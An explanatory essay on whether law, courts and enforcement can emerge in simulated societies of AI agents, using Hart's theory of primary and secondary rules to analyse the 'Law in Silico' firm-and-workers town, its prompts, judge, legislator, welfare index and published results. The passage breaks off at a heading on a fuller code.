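# Whether law and its enforcement can emerge among AI agents that start without any

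## What a legal vacuum is and what would count as law arising in it

Researchers have begun to build small simulated societies of AI agents that talk, bargain, quarrel and sometimes cooperate, and a few research groups have used them to study law. Such a simulation might show whether rules, courts or punishment can emerge among agents that start without any of them, and whether these change how the agents behave.

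*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) placed one firm and three workers in an isolated simulated town and ran the simulation from several starting points. The no-law setting had no law and nobody to make any. The empty-code setting had a working court and legislator but an empty law code. The basic-law setting had the same institutions and three basic labour laws. The firm pursued profit, the workers pursued pay, safety and shorter hours, and the researchers recorded how the rules developed and how the workers fared.

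Whether law arose in that town depends a lot on what was missing at the start and on how one defines law.

### Agents and simulated societies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. An LLM agent, in the textbook definition from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is such a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that runs the model in a loop. In each round, the harness assembles the text for the model to read, takes the model's answer, carries out the action in it and feeds the result into the next round. For example, a worker in a simulated town might get a paragraph with the date, the worker's savings and the news that the firm has cut wages. The model answers that the worker will complain to the court. Another part of the program works out what follows, and the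 outcome goes into the next turn's paragraph.

Without a memory, an agent would produce a string of unrelated replies. Generative Agents, a 2023 system that many later simulations build on, keeps a diary in plain language. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), the program retrieves relevant entries, condenses them into broader reflections and uses both to plan. In simpler settings, a log of past actions can be enough. The model itself usually stays fixed during a run and only the text it receives changes, so when an agent "learns" that theft brings a fine, the lesson lasts only as long as it stays in the log.

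An agent society is a group of such agents in a shared environment, where one agent's actions change the situation the others face. Most researchers who build agent societies are doing social simulation, which *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) defines as the use of computational models to study how individual thinking, decisions and interaction produce collective phenomena. In this work, the agents stand in for people. Researchers can also study the agents for their own sake, to learn what AI programs do when left together without rules. The same run can be good evidence about people and poor evidence about AI programs, or the reverse.

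### Habits, norms, rules and laws

The distinctions that matter most here come from *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart distinguishes habits from rules by comparing a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but going to the cinema is only a habit, since nobody criticises a member who stays at home. Baring the head is a rule because a man who keeps his hat on meets criticism, the others regard his lapse as a good reason for it, and at least some of them see bare heads as a standard for the whole group.

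Hart calls the last of these features the internal aspect of rules. People show it when they criticise themselves and others, demand conformity and admit that a rebuke was fair. Hart denies that it is a feeling of compulsion, since a swindler can have an obligation to pay the rent and feel nothing. Researchers studying LLM agents can look for all of these behaviours in a transcript, but the wording can mislead them, because a language model can fluently produce "ought" and "unfair" whether or not the group has any rule.

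Social norms are informal rules that people follow conditionally. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that people follow them because they think others follow them and believe that everyone should. Other people's noncompliance is therefore a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for murder, which a moral norm forbids unconditionally. A convention, such as using the sign language everyone else uses, needs less support than a social norm because following it already serves each person's interest. Social norms often require people to act against their immediate interest, so they depend on praise, gossip and shaming. Bicchieri gives the example of employment, where a contract formally regulates the relation but blacklisting and loss of reputation often have more influence on how people behave.

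Bicchieri defines a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state formally establishes. This definition works for most purposes, but it rules out law in a group without a state, whatever the members do. Hart's account is more useful here because it concerns how the rules fit together and leaves open who made them.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the central chapter of the book, Hart divides rules into two kinds. Primary rules tell people what they must or must not do: do not steal, pay what you owe. Secondary rules are about the primary ones, and settle how to identify them, how to change them and how to decide whether someone has broken one. To show why the second kind matters, Hart imagines a society that has only the first. It has no legislature, no courts and no officials, and the general attitude of the group towards its own standards is the only means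 of control. Hart thinks a small community with close ties and a stable environment could live this way. Anything larger or less settled would run into trouble of three sorts:

- **Uncertainty.** When people disagree about what the rules are, they have no text and no person to consult. The remedy is a rule of recognition, which in its simplest form is an agreement that a certain list or inscription is authoritative.
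- **Rigidity.** Rules change only by slow growth and decay, and nobody can repeal an old one or enact a new one on purpose. The remedy is a rule of change, which gives some person or body the power to do so.
- **Inefficient enforcement.** Quarrels over whether somebody broke a rule go on without end, and punishment falls to the injured party or to the group at large, with the risk of vendettas. The remedy is a rule of adjudication, which gives someone the power to decide the matter finally.

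Hart says the lack of an authoritative decision seems to be a worse defect than the lack of official punishment, since many societies acquired judges long before they took punishment out of private hands. Hart also notes that introducing one remedy can introduce another. If a court has the authority to decide that someone broke a rule, its judgments are bound to count as statements of what the rules are, so a society with a court also has at least a rudimentary rule of recognition.

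Hart thought each remedy could count as a step out of the pre-legal world, and that all three together make what is "indisputably a legal system". On this scale, an agent society might get part of the way to a legal system.

Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, calls Hart's story a fable and points out that Hart has no need to care whether any real legal system began this way. So a simulation isn't wrong just because it reaches courts before it has settled customs. Gardner also discusses critics who complain that Hart, by describing the absence of law as a set of defects, implicitly recommends law. A similar concern applies to the firm-and-workers town, where better-off workers are not a reliable sign that law has arrived. A legal system can be cruel or corrupt and still be a legal system, and workers can do well for a while by striking.

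### Three kinds of vacuum

"Legal vacuum" can mean that a group has no rules, that it has no institutions for making and applying rules, or that its members have no prior knowledge of law. These conditions don't always occur together, even in ordinary situations.

Suppose strangers arrive at a new mining site, far from any government. They have no agreed rules and no institutions to appeal to, but they do have prior knowledge, because they all grew up with property, promises and trials. When two of them want the same patch of ground, they will probably draw on what they remember from home. If the miners come to accept that a man who leaves his tools on a patch keeps it, the site has a primary rule but still no institution. If they then start to bring their disputes to a meeting and treat its decisions as final, they have taken one of Hart's steps.

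A chat group with a moderator and no posted rules is a harder case. The moderator can delete messages and expel members, but there is no written rule to break. Perhaps the group has no rules at first. But after the moderator has deleted advertisements for three weeks, members will infer that advertising is forbidden. Hart describes this process when he explains how judgments become a source of law, though he warns that inferring rules from particular decisions is unreliable. One could also object that the group had a rule from the first day, namely that the moderator's decisions stand. Whether it did depends on how members regard those decisions. If they comply only because the moderator can delete their messages, they are like Hart's man held at gunpoint, who is obliged to hand over his money but has no obligation to. If they accept that moderating is the moderator's job, and complain when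 a deletion goes beyond it, the group has an unwritten secondary rule.

Leaving knowledge aside for a moment, rules and institutions give four possible starting states.

| | No institutions at the start | Institutions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules at the start** | Strangers at a new mining site; the no-law setting | A chat group with a moderator and no posted rules; the empty-code setting |
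| **Rules at the start** | Hart's pre-legal society | An ordinary state; the basic-law setting |

The empty-code town starts with what Hart's society lacks. Hart's people know what they owe one another but have nobody to settle doubts, while the town has a judge and a legislator but no laws for them to apply. The town does have secondary rules, because the researchers specified that the court decides who broke the law and that the legislator's text is the law. It lacks only primary rules. The court also follows the principle that there can be no penalty without a law, so the judge cannot build up rules by punishing first, as the chat moderator does, and the legislator has to write them. A run that starts this way can therefore show a legislature writing the first laws, but not the change Hart's fable describes, in which a society that already shares rules develops offices to maintain them.

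The table omits the third kind of vacuum because no current LLM agent is in one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have strong prior knowledge of law. Removing that knowledge would require training a model on text without statutes, contracts and court reports, and probably without most novels and newspapers.

### What each claim would require

"Law emerged" is usually shorthand for one of several narrower claims, and they need different evidence.

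Similar behaviour among agents is not enough to show that rules emerged. This matters more for LLM agents than for people, since a whole society of them may run on one model and behave alike for that reason alone. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents from three model families draw supplies from a common store in groups of four, then asked each agent how much it would take at every level of withdrawal by the others. Between 92% and 100% of each family's agents fell into the same cooperative type, whereas in comparable human experiments about 30% of people are free riders. The comparison is loose, because no agent's withdrawals could hurt another and there was nothing to free-ride on. Still, the agents were this uniform without any need to cooperate, which is a reason to discount uniform behaviour as a sign of rules.

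Hart's church example suggests also looking at whether departures draw criticism and whether the culprit accepts that the criticism has a basis. Bicchieri's account suggests testing an agent by telling it that the others have stopped complying. Its own compliance should weaken if it was following a social norm. If it keeps complying, the behaviour more likely comes from its training or instructions than from the group.

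To show that courts emerged, a study needs agents who start without a judge and come to treat someone's decision as final. A respected agent whose advice the others happen to take is not yet a court. Hart has a good test for this, which he applies to lawmakers but which also works for judges. In his imaginary kingdom, the subjects habitually obey King Rex, but that habit gives his son no right to rule when Rex dies. Only a rule about succession can do that. Similarly, if the agent who settles disputes leaves and its replacement's first ruling binds the parties immediately, the society has an office of judge. The test can't be applied to runs in which the designers have already appointed the judge.

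Enforcement is the hardest of the three to define. *Institutional AI* (2026) draws a common distinction between regimentation, which makes an act impossible, and enforcement in a narrower sense, which means watching for breaches and punishing them. In the chat group, a filter that blocks swear words is regimentation, and expelling a member who swears is a sanction. Both are enforcement in the ordinary sense because both make a rule take effect, but a filter that the software's designer installed did not emerge among the members. For enforcement to emerge, the agents themselves must start to block or punish, and they must do it because someone broke a rule. Workers who smash a machine after a pay cut are retaliating for a harm. Their act begins to look like a sanction if they do it because the firm broke a wage agreement, and would do the same on behalf of a colleague. Enforcement does not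 require officials. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the enforcement of emergent norms as distributed and informal, much like the diffuse pressure in Hart's pre-legal society.

Downes and colleagues would set a still stricter condition. They argue that punishment and defection exist only among parties with something to lose, and that a language model has nothing to lose, whatever number the simulation assigns it. In one version of their experiment, agents whose reserves ran out were permanently removed. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in that version were removed because they took too little from a store they could have drawn on without harming anyone. The agents seem to have followed the scenario's story and ignored the payoffs. Downes and colleagues call this result suggestive rather than a test, which seems right. Their objection is strongest when the agents stand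 in for people, who do have something to lose. If the question is only whether AI agents punish breaches and whether breaches then become rarer, one can count punishments and breaches without deciding whether the agents care about being punished.

### Emergence as a matter of degree

All these claims use the word "emerge", which has a technical sense and a looser one. The technical sense comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997), which calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the workings of the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The only known way to find out whether one starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows for ever is to run it, and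 it settles down after 1,103 steps. The cell rule fixes every step, although nobody put the number 1,103 into the rule.

Agent societies pass Bedau's test almost too easily, because hardly anything that a handful of language models will do over four simulated months, including the exact wording of a strike notice, can be worked out without running them. For law, we therefore have to rely more on the looser sense of emergence, in which a rule has emerged if nobody wrote it in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* similarly describes norms that arise "without planning or design" from individuals' interactions.

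Both senses come in degrees. A result may take more or less running to derive, and Bedau allows for stricter and looser versions of the condition. More relevant here, designers can specify more or less of the result in advance. Suppose the members of the chat group are LLM agents. If the designer's instructions forbid advertising, the ban has not emerged at all. If the instructions tell the agents to propose rules and vote on them, the designer has decided that there will be rules, and the agents decide only their content. If the designer gives the agents a crowded room and a mute button but doesn't mention rules, and they begin muting advertisers and defending the practice when challenged, then both the rule and its enforcement are arguably their own. Even then, the designer chose to include the mute button, and the model was almost certainly trained on the rules of many internet forums.

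## How the simulated town of one firm and three workers works

The agents in *Law in Silico* know their town only through prompts, the text that the program gives the model at every turn. Wang and colleagues printed the starting values and most of the prompts in their October 2025 preprint, so readers can see what the designers decided in advance and could rebuild much of the town. In the July 2026 version, they also apply the laws that develop in small simulations to large simulated populations.

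### The town and its starting values

The shared background story describes a small, remote town where one company employs all the residents. Outside businesses and workers are scarce, so the residents would find it hard to get other jobs and the company would find it hard to replace them.

A run covers four months, from 1 January to 30 April. Each month has two two-week turns, so every agent acts eight times. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes the decisions of the firm and the workers and also runs the legal system. Wang and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 1 so that strategies would vary. They ran each setting six times.

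| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Firm's capital | 100,000 |
| Each worker's cash | 2,000 |
| Each worker's living cost | 1,500 a month |
| Hourly wage | 30 |
| Working week | 40 hours |
| Safety spending | 500 a month |

The researchers chose the wage and living cost to resemble those of manual workers outside the big cities of developed countries. The program counts a month as four weeks, so a worker earns 4,800 a month and has 3,300 left after living costs. A long dispute is much more dangerous for the workers than for the firm. Workers who lose all pay can live on the 2,000 they start with for about forty days, while the firm could pay all three workers for nearly seven months without earning anything.

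### The firm and the workers

In the firm's prompt, the model plays the company's "strategic AI core", whose sole mission is to increase capital and stay profitable in the long run. Profit depends on the hours the workers put in, the safety spending and the hourly wage. The prompt includes a warning that a quick profit today might lead to a larger loss tomorrow. On its turn, the firm can choose to sue a worker but not to fire one. This seems inconsistent with the workers' prompt, which mentions the risk of dismissal and has a status line for workers the company has terminated.

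The workers' goals are to improve their own welfare, which includes cash in hand, pay, safety and hours, and never to run out of money, because a worker without money cannot survive. They are prompted to balance getting cash now against pursuing lasting improvements, such as by fighting for permanently better conditions.

The program draws each worker's character at random. Ages run from 18 to 45, a worker has a 65% chance of being male, and the jobs include welder, packager and forklift driver. Each worker is also introverted, extroverted or in between, avoids risk, seeks it or is neutral about it, and is either patient or short-tempered. Finally, each tends to be aggressive, conciliatory, passive or opportunistic. If the four tendencies are equally likely, 42% of towns have no aggressive worker. Results from two settings could therefore differ partly because their towns had different workers,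 and six runs may be too few to average this out.

Both prompts explicitly permit illegal acts. The firm may choose unsafe working conditions, and the workers may choose unsanctioned protests or sabotage, if they believe the reward outweighs the risk. This permission is useful because developers train most language models to avoid wrongdoing, and agents that never considered breaking a law would reveal little about what laws do. But it also presents every law as a risk to weigh against a gain. If the firm obeys a wage law, it may do so only because it thinks the risk of breaking the law outweighs the reward, and Hart would not count that as accepting the law as a standard.

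The shared background story ends by stating that the town has no laws, regulations or court, and that people can resolve conflicts only through private negotiation or "more direct means". This fits the no-law setting, but Wang and colleagues describe the story as common to all agents and print no other version. If they left the passage in when they added a court, a worker in the basic-law setting would read that the town has no laws and then, further down the same prompt, a list of its current laws. That worker might trust the court less than the researchers intended.

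### From the firm's move to its consequences

The firm moves first in each turn. Its prompt lists its capital, its base monthly profit, the current terms of work, the laws, any summons, and what the workers did in the previous turn. The model reasons in one part of its answer and then states one action in a single sentence, such as cutting the hourly wage to 24.

Each worker then responds in one sentence. Workers see the firm's new move, their own finances, the laws, and a summary of what all the workers did in the previous turn. They do not see each other's current choices, so they can strike together only by chance or by planning over two turns. One worker can call for a strike, and the others can read the call in the next summary and decide whether to join.

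Agents can write whatever they like, so a language model called the Game Master decides what each sentence leads to, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game. The Game Master describes the direct result of an action, its economic effect on the firm and the workers, its effect on welfare, and the risk that it breaks a law. It gives economic effects in words such as "Minor Loss" because the prompt rules out specific numbers.

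The Game Master also decides who worked. It counts strikers, protesters and saboteurs as not working, but someone who discussed a possible strike while staying at the machine still counts as working. If a worker claims to have both worked a full shift and blocked the factory gates all day, the Game Master must treat the claim as contradictory and count the worker as absent. Filing a lawsuit normally counts as working, so a worker can sue without losing pay. The designers thus made suing cost workers less than striking wherever the town has a court. They also wrote into the Game Master's prompt that a strike or protest has a significant impact on both the firm and the participants, so the agents did not discover the harm from strikes for themselves.

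The preprint does not explain how a phrase like "Minor Loss" becomes an amount of money or how hours, wages and safety spending combine into profit, so a reader could not rebuild the town from the preprint alone. MuLabPKU, apparently the research group's code page, lists a public repository for the paper that may contain the missing formulas.

### How the judge decides

A worker who wants to sue must give the reason in the action sentence, and that sentence becomes the claim. The judge then receives the names of the two parties, the claim, the context of the case, the complete law code and the town's average terms of work.

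The judge's instructions follow the principle of no penalty without a law. The judge must apply the written code mechanically and may not use real-world legal knowledge, personal ethics or common sense. If the defendant's act does not explicitly violate an article of the code, the verdict must be "not guilty", however unfair the act may seem. A guilty verdict must cite the article violated.

The judge works in four steps:

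1. Summarise what the defendant did.
2. Find and quote the articles that cover it.
3. Compare the act with the articles and reach a verdict.
4. After a guilty verdict, calculate what the defendant must pay.

A guilty defendant may owe compensation and a penalty. Compensation goes to the plaintiff and covers the difference between what the plaintiff should have received under the law and what they did receive. The penalty is a fine paid to the state. Both amounts must follow from figures or formulas in the code, and if an article contains none, the amount is zero. Wang and colleagues separate judging from enforcement in their general description of the framework, but in the town's prompts the judge does both calculations. The prompts include no appeal and no stage at which the losing side could refuse to pay.

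Without the strict instructions, the model in the empty-code setting might convict the firm under labour law learned in training, and the legislator would have nothing to do.

A judge cannot always apply a text mechanically. In the basic-law setting, the penalty for paying less than 30 an hour is 200% of "the total wages owed". Suppose the firm pays a worker 29 an hour for the 80 hours of a turn. The fine is 160 if the phrase refers to the missing wages, but 4,800 if it refers to all the wages due for that turn. The judge has to pick one reading without the common sense that a human judge would use, because the prompt excludes it.

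### How lawsuits become laws

At the end of the month, the legislator reads the current code and a summary of the month's lawsuits. Its goal is to keep society fair and stable through laws that are clear, effective and proportionate. It may propose a change only if the lawsuits give clear evidence of a problem, and it must not legislate on hypothetical issues.

The legislator first counts the guilty verdicts under each law. It then looks for problems. The prompt describes the common ones: a penalty too small to deter anyone, a law with no penalty or compensation, and a harmful act that went unpunished because no law clearly covers it. For each problem, the legislator amends a law or creates a new one. Every law has a description, a penalty, a compensation rule and a period. The period determines whether the penalty applies once per violation or in every turn that the violation lasts.

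The prompt gives more than four or five violations in a month as an example of weak deterrence. Three workers with two actions each can file at most six individual suits a month, so a law would reach that number only if the workers used nearly all their actions to sue. The figure is only an example, though, and the legislator may act on fewer cases.

Wang and colleagues also show the legislator the town's average wage (30), weekly hours (40) and safety spending (500), which match the thresholds in the three laws of the basic-law setting. A legislator with an empty code can therefore turn the average wage into a minimum without working out what a decent wage would be. The prompt also lists the facts the judge will have for calculating payments: the wage, weekly hours, safety spending, overtime arrangement and company profit. These facts make laws about pay and hours easy to write, but a law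 against intimidating a worker, for example, would need a fixed fine, and none of the listed facts would help set the amount.

The legislator learns about problems only from lawsuits, so it won't hear of a harm that nobody sues over. It also always acts late. If it meets at the end of every month, the first new law takes effect in February, and the last of its four meetings can't change anyone's behaviour because the run ends at the end of April.

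### The welfare index

The researchers measure how well a worker is doing with a welfare index from 0 to 100. They place each of four quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 by its position between a fixed minimum and maximum, reverse the scale for hours so that shorter hours score higher, and combine the results with fixed weights. Safety has a weight of 0.15, and wage, hours and cash share the remaining 0.85 equally, which gives each about 0.2833. At the start of a run, the calculation looks like this:

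| Quantity | Range | Starting value | Scaled value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | 0 to 600 | 500 | 0.833 | 12.5 |
| Hourly wage | 0 to 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Hours, reversed | 20 to 168 | 40 | 0.865 | 24.5 |
| Cash | 0 to 18,000 | 2,000 | 0.111 | 3.1 |
| **Welfare index** | | | | **about 54** |

This calculation assumes the hours are weekly, because the published code refers only to "total hours". The maximum of 168 supports this, since that is the number of hours in a week. If the hours were monthly, with 160 for a full month, the index would start at about 31, below the bottom of the published welfare charts. The code also doesn't combine the four scaled values, so the final step of weighting, adding and multiplying by 100 follows the paper's description of a weighted sum.

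Some changes in working conditions affect the index much more than others. If the firm stops all safety spending, each worker's score falls by 12.5 points. A wage cut from 30 to 20 lowers the score by 4.7 points straight away and by more later, as the worker saves less. Ten extra hours a week take off only 1.9 points. Raising the working week from 40 to 60 hours at the ordinary wage takes off 3.8 points, but the extra pay of 2,400 a month adds back almost as much in the first month. After that the worker scores higher than before, though most people would not call a 60-hour week at ordinary pay an improvement.

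Savings have an even larger effect on the welfare index. If the firm keeps the opening terms and everybody works for four months, each worker saves 3,300 a month and ends with 15,200. The index then rises from about 54 to about 75 without any law or any improvement in conditions, so a rising index is not evidence that the rules are working. The useful comparison is between settings at the same date, although even then a worker who went on strike in February will have less cash in April.

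Every prompt shows the worker its own index and lists what goes into it, but not the weights. So the workers are trying to raise the same number that the researchers use to judge the outcome.

### A wage cut under an empty code

The following dispute and its figures are invented for illustration and do not come from any run. In the first turn of January, the firm cuts the hourly wage from 30 to 24. A welder sues for the missing 6 an hour. The judge accepts that the firm cut the wage but finds no article about wages, because the legal code is empty. The judge rules "not guilty" and orders no penalty or compensation. The firm pays 24 again in the second turn, and by the end of the month the welder has lost 960.

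The legislator then reads the summary and finds a claim that failed because no law covered it, which counts as a gap. The town's average wage is 30, so the legislator creates an article that requires the company to pay at least 30 an hour. For every turn in which an employer pays less, it must compensate the worker for the shortfall and pay a fine of twice that amount.

In the first turn of February, the firm still pays 24 an hour and the welder sues again. This time the judge can cite an article. The shortfall is 6 an hour for 80 hours, so the welder gets 480 and the firm pays a fine of 960. The welder does not recover the 960 lost in January, because the cut was not yet illegal.

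The firm's reaction should now depend on the other two workers. Underpaying all three saves it 1,440 a turn, the same amount the welder's suit costs it. It loses money if a second worker sues, but if only the welder keeps suing, it breaks even and has no financial reason to stop underpaying. In that case, the two guilty verdicts in February would fall well short of the legislator's example of weak deterrence.

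### The settings

Wang and colleagues varied the legal system and kept the rest of the town the same. The main comparisons use the first five settings in the table, and the others are additional experiments.

| Setting | Starts from | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No-law | No code, court or legislator | Agents can only negotiate, protest or take other direct action |
| Empty-code | Court and legislator, no laws | Laws can develop from lawsuits |
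| Basic-law | Court, legislator and three labour laws | Laws can develop from an existing code |
| Corruption | Empty-code setting | With a probability of 0.7, a ruling or legislative decision in the workers' favour flips to favour the firm |
| High litigation costs | Basic-law setting | A plaintiff pays 200 and counts as absent from work |
| Biased institutions | Empty-code setting | Court and legislature lean towards the firm in one version and towards the workers in the other |
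| Opinion of the law | Empty-code setting | Workers start with a positive or a negative view of a neutral legal system |
| Fuller code | Court, legislator and four laws | The opening laws cover more of the ways to exploit workers |

The three laws of the basic-law setting concern pay, overtime and safety. The first sets the minimum wage of 30, with the ambiguous penalty described earlier and compensation for the shortfall. The second counts hours beyond 40 a week as overtime and requires the firm to pay at least one and a half times the normal wage for them. If the firm doesn't, it owes the worker the unpaid overtime wages plus a penalty of the same amount. The third requires the firm to spend at least 500 a month on safety and fines it the difference if it spends less. Workers receive no compensation under the safety law, so they have less reason to sue over unsafe conditions than over unpaid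 wages. All three laws bind only the firm, so if a worker smashes a machine, the firm has no law to sue under until the legislator writes one.

Some of the settings change more than their names suggest. Under high litigation costs, a worker who sues pays a fee of 200 and also loses 2,400 in pay if the absence from work lasts a whole turn. Together these exceed the worker's opening savings. In the experiment with biased institutions, the workers' prompt has a slot that the programmers labelled as a call for lawsuits, so the workers may have had extra encouragement to sue. In the corruption setting, the firm's prompt has an extra passage about the corruption, so the firm can know that the court favours it before its first move.

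## Starting with no courts, with an empty law code, and with basic labour laws

In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues report that workers' average welfare, on their index from 0 to 100, was 58.75 in the town without law, 67.52 in the town with a court and an empty code, and 74.72 in the town that started with three labour laws. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from law, because the index also counts savings, and workers lose pay whenever they strike.

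The table gives the average per run, with the standard deviation after the ± to show how widely the values spread around that average. The last column reports a separate experiment in which the town started with four broader laws.

| Per run | No-law | Empty-code | Basic-law | Fuller code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and sabotage | 8 | 5.67 | 2.83 | 5.67 |
| Normal work | 11.2 | 13 | 14.17 | 12.5 |
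| Workers' lawsuits | none (5.8 negotiations) | 7 ± 3.46 | 5.5 ± 2.87 | 6.17 ± 1.77 |
| Firm's lawsuits | 0 | 0.83 ± 1.07 | 1.83 ± 1.77 | 0.83 ± 0.9 |
| Welfare index | 58.75 ± 11.80 | 67.52 ± 7.21 | 74.72 ± 7.35 | no average given |

In each run, three workers take eight turns each, for a total of 24 actions. The first three rows add up to between 22.5 and 25.7 in every column, so they seem to be counts of worker actions, with a few actions missing or counted twice. If so, the workers spent about a third of their turns on protest or sabotage in the no-law town, a quarter in the empty-code town and an eighth in the basic-law town.

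### No law and no court

Without a court, the workers mostly negotiated or protested, depending largely on the character the program had assigned them. Calm workers negotiated, while aggressive and opportunistic ones protested. Protest became more likely when negotiation failed, and some workers went on strike or damaged company property. The firm made small concessions to stop this, and early in the run the workers were slightly better off than those in the empty-code town.

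The gains didn't last, because the firm kept looking for ways to cut pay and spending. It also tried to split the workers by offering some of them bonuses, such as a higher overtime rate or more spending on safety. Wang and colleagues counted eight such attempts over the six runs. After seven of them, fewer than two of the three workers kept protesting. The researchers conclude that the offers undermined the workers' unity and left welfare moderate and unstable.

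The count of seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. There were eight protests over eight turns, an average of one protester per turn. If each worker had protested at random in a third of the turns, fewer than two would have been protesting in about 74% of turns, or roughly six out of eight, without any bonus. The firm presumably made its offers when a protest was larger than usual, so this comparison somewhat understates the evidence for the researchers' conclusion. A fair test would measure how often protests by two or three workers shrank in the next turn when the firm offered nothing, since some would have shrunk anyway as the strikers' savings ran out.

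These episodes would also have been a good place to look for a rule among the workers. Suppose one worker takes the bonus and goes back to the machine. If the other two criticise this as a betrayal, and the first accepts that they have a point, the town has something like Hart's rule about hats in church. It has no such rule if they only notice that the strike is now weaker. The no-law runs contain clear cases of bargaining and retaliation, but Wang and colleagues counted actions and did not report how the workers judged one another, so the published results don't show whether the workers developed any rules.

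### A court with an empty code

In the empty-code town, the workers began peacefully by filing lawsuits to warn the firm, but the judge had no law to apply and the firm ignored the suits. The workers then turned to protests and strikes. In the second month, the legislature started to close the gaps that the lawsuits had exposed, and suing became a better option. The firm moved on to practices the new laws didn't cover, but once the more common gaps had closed, welfare settled at a higher level than in the no-law town.

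These workers were at first slightly worse off than workers with no court, plausibly because the court drew them away from striking, which was winning concessions in the no-law town, and gave them nothing in return. If so, a court without laws can for a time be worse for the weaker side than no court. But Wang and colleagues call the difference slight and give no figure for it, so it could easily be due to chance.

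The failed lawsuits still left a record that the legislator later used to write the first laws. In the no-law town, a strike that won a raise left no such record, and the workers had to start from scratch in the next dispute.

The number of lawsuits varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about half the average. A legislator who reads three complaints in four months will probably write a different code from one who reads ten. Wang and colleagues print the legislator's instructions and the blank form for a new law, but they quote no law that a legislator wrote in any run, and the abstract of the July 2026 version doesn't describe one either. They also don't report how many laws each run produced or how many lawsuits succeeded. The only kind of change they describe is an increase in fines.

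Without an example of these laws, we know that they appeared but little about what the legislators contributed. If all six codes only turned the averages in the legislator's prompt into minimums, the legislators did little more than copy. A rule against buying off individual strikers would be more impressive, because nothing in the prompt suggests it.

### Three laws from the first day

The basic-law town starts with this code, here slightly shortened:

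| Law | What the firm must do | Penalty, paid to the state | Compensation, paid to the worker | When the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay at least 30 an hour | 200% of "the total wages owed" | The full wage shortfall | Once per violation |
| Overtime | Pay at least 150% of the standard hourly wage beyond 40 hours a week | 100% of the unpaid overtime wages | The unpaid overtime wages | Once per violation |
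| Safety | Spend at least 500 a month | The difference between actual spending and 500 | None | In every turn of the violation |

The laws differ in how strongly they discourage the firm from underpaying its workers. Suppose it makes all three work 50 hours a week and pays them the ordinary wage for every hour. In a two-week turn, each worker does 20 hours of overtime and is underpaid by 15 an hour, or 300 in total, so the firm saves 900. A worker who sues gets 300 and the state gets another 300, so a single lawsuit costs the firm 600 and it still keeps 300. It loses money only if at least two workers sue. Under the wage law, one lawsuit is enough to cancel the saving if the judge takes "the total wages owed" to mean the missing wages.

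The safety law can be stricter than it first appears. A firm that stops all safety spending saves 250 a turn. If anybody sues, the judge has to apply the stated penalty in full for every turn and may not convert monthly amounts. Under a literal reading, the fine is therefore 500 a turn, twice the saving.

With these laws in place, the workers protested half as often as in the empty-code town and did slightly more normal work. They also filed slightly fewer lawsuits, 5.5 per run versus 7, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that a starting code made the workers less inclined to sue.

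The firm sued more often in the basic-law town than in the empty-code town, at 1.83 times per run compared with 0.83. This is odd because all three starting laws bind only the firm. Either it filed lawsuits that were certain to fail, as the workers did under the empty code, or the legislator later wrote laws that also applied to the workers. Wang and colleagues don't report the outcomes of these lawsuits. They say little about what happened in this town because they used it mainly as the comparison for their experiment on the cost of litigation.

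### Where the head start came from

The three minimums match the town's starting terms, so the firm can obey the whole code by changing nothing. From the first turn, the code makes it illegal to worsen pay or safety. A worker whose wage falls in early January can sue in the same turn and win.

Under the empty code, a wage cut at the start of January goes unpunished at least until the legislator meets at the end of the month. It can go unpunished for much longer if the workers strike and nobody sues.

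The delay itself costs the workers rather little. If the firm cuts the wage from 30 to 24 for the whole of January, each worker loses 960. Even after the old wage returns, that loss lowers the welfare index by 1.5 points because the worker has less in savings. A worker who protests for one turn loses 2,400 in pay at the opening wage, which lowers the index by 3.8 points. The protests that follow a wage cut can therefore easily cost workers more than the cut itself.

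If the firm never changed its terms and everybody worked throughout, each worker would finish April with an index of about 75. We can use the protest counts to estimate roughly how much pay was lost to protests, subtract it, and compare the result with the published averages.

| | No-law | Empty-code | Basic-law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests per worker | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Points lost through missed pay | 10.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
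| Expected index on the opening terms, after missed pay | 65.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| Published average | 58.75 | 67.52 | 74.72 |

On this estimate, missed pay explains about a third of the gap between the no-law and empty-code towns, and about half of the gap between the empty-code and basic-law towns. In the empty-code town, it explains nearly all of the shortfall from 75. Only the no-law workers ended up clearly below what they would have had on the opening terms, which suggests that the firm worsened their conditions and kept them worse. Much of the benefit of law to these workers may therefore have been that they did not have to strike, rather than that they had higher wages or safer work.

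The basic-law workers finished about three points above the estimate, so they seem to have gained something beyond the opening terms. Higher wages or long hours could account for this. A month of 60-hour weeks at the legal overtime rate adds 5.7 points through savings, which is more than the 3.8 points that the longer hours subtract while they last.

The estimate rests on two uncertain assumptions: that a protester loses a full turn's pay at the opening wage, and that the published averages describe the workers late in the run. Wang and colleagues don't state which period the averages cover, but a late-run figure is more likely. They write that welfare in the empty-code town "stabilizes" at its figure. Also, if the basic-law average covered the whole run, a steady rise from 54 would have to end at about 95, but the highest mark on the welfare charts is 80. Separate results for wages, hours,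 safety and cash would settle the matter, but the researchers published only the combined index.

### A fuller code

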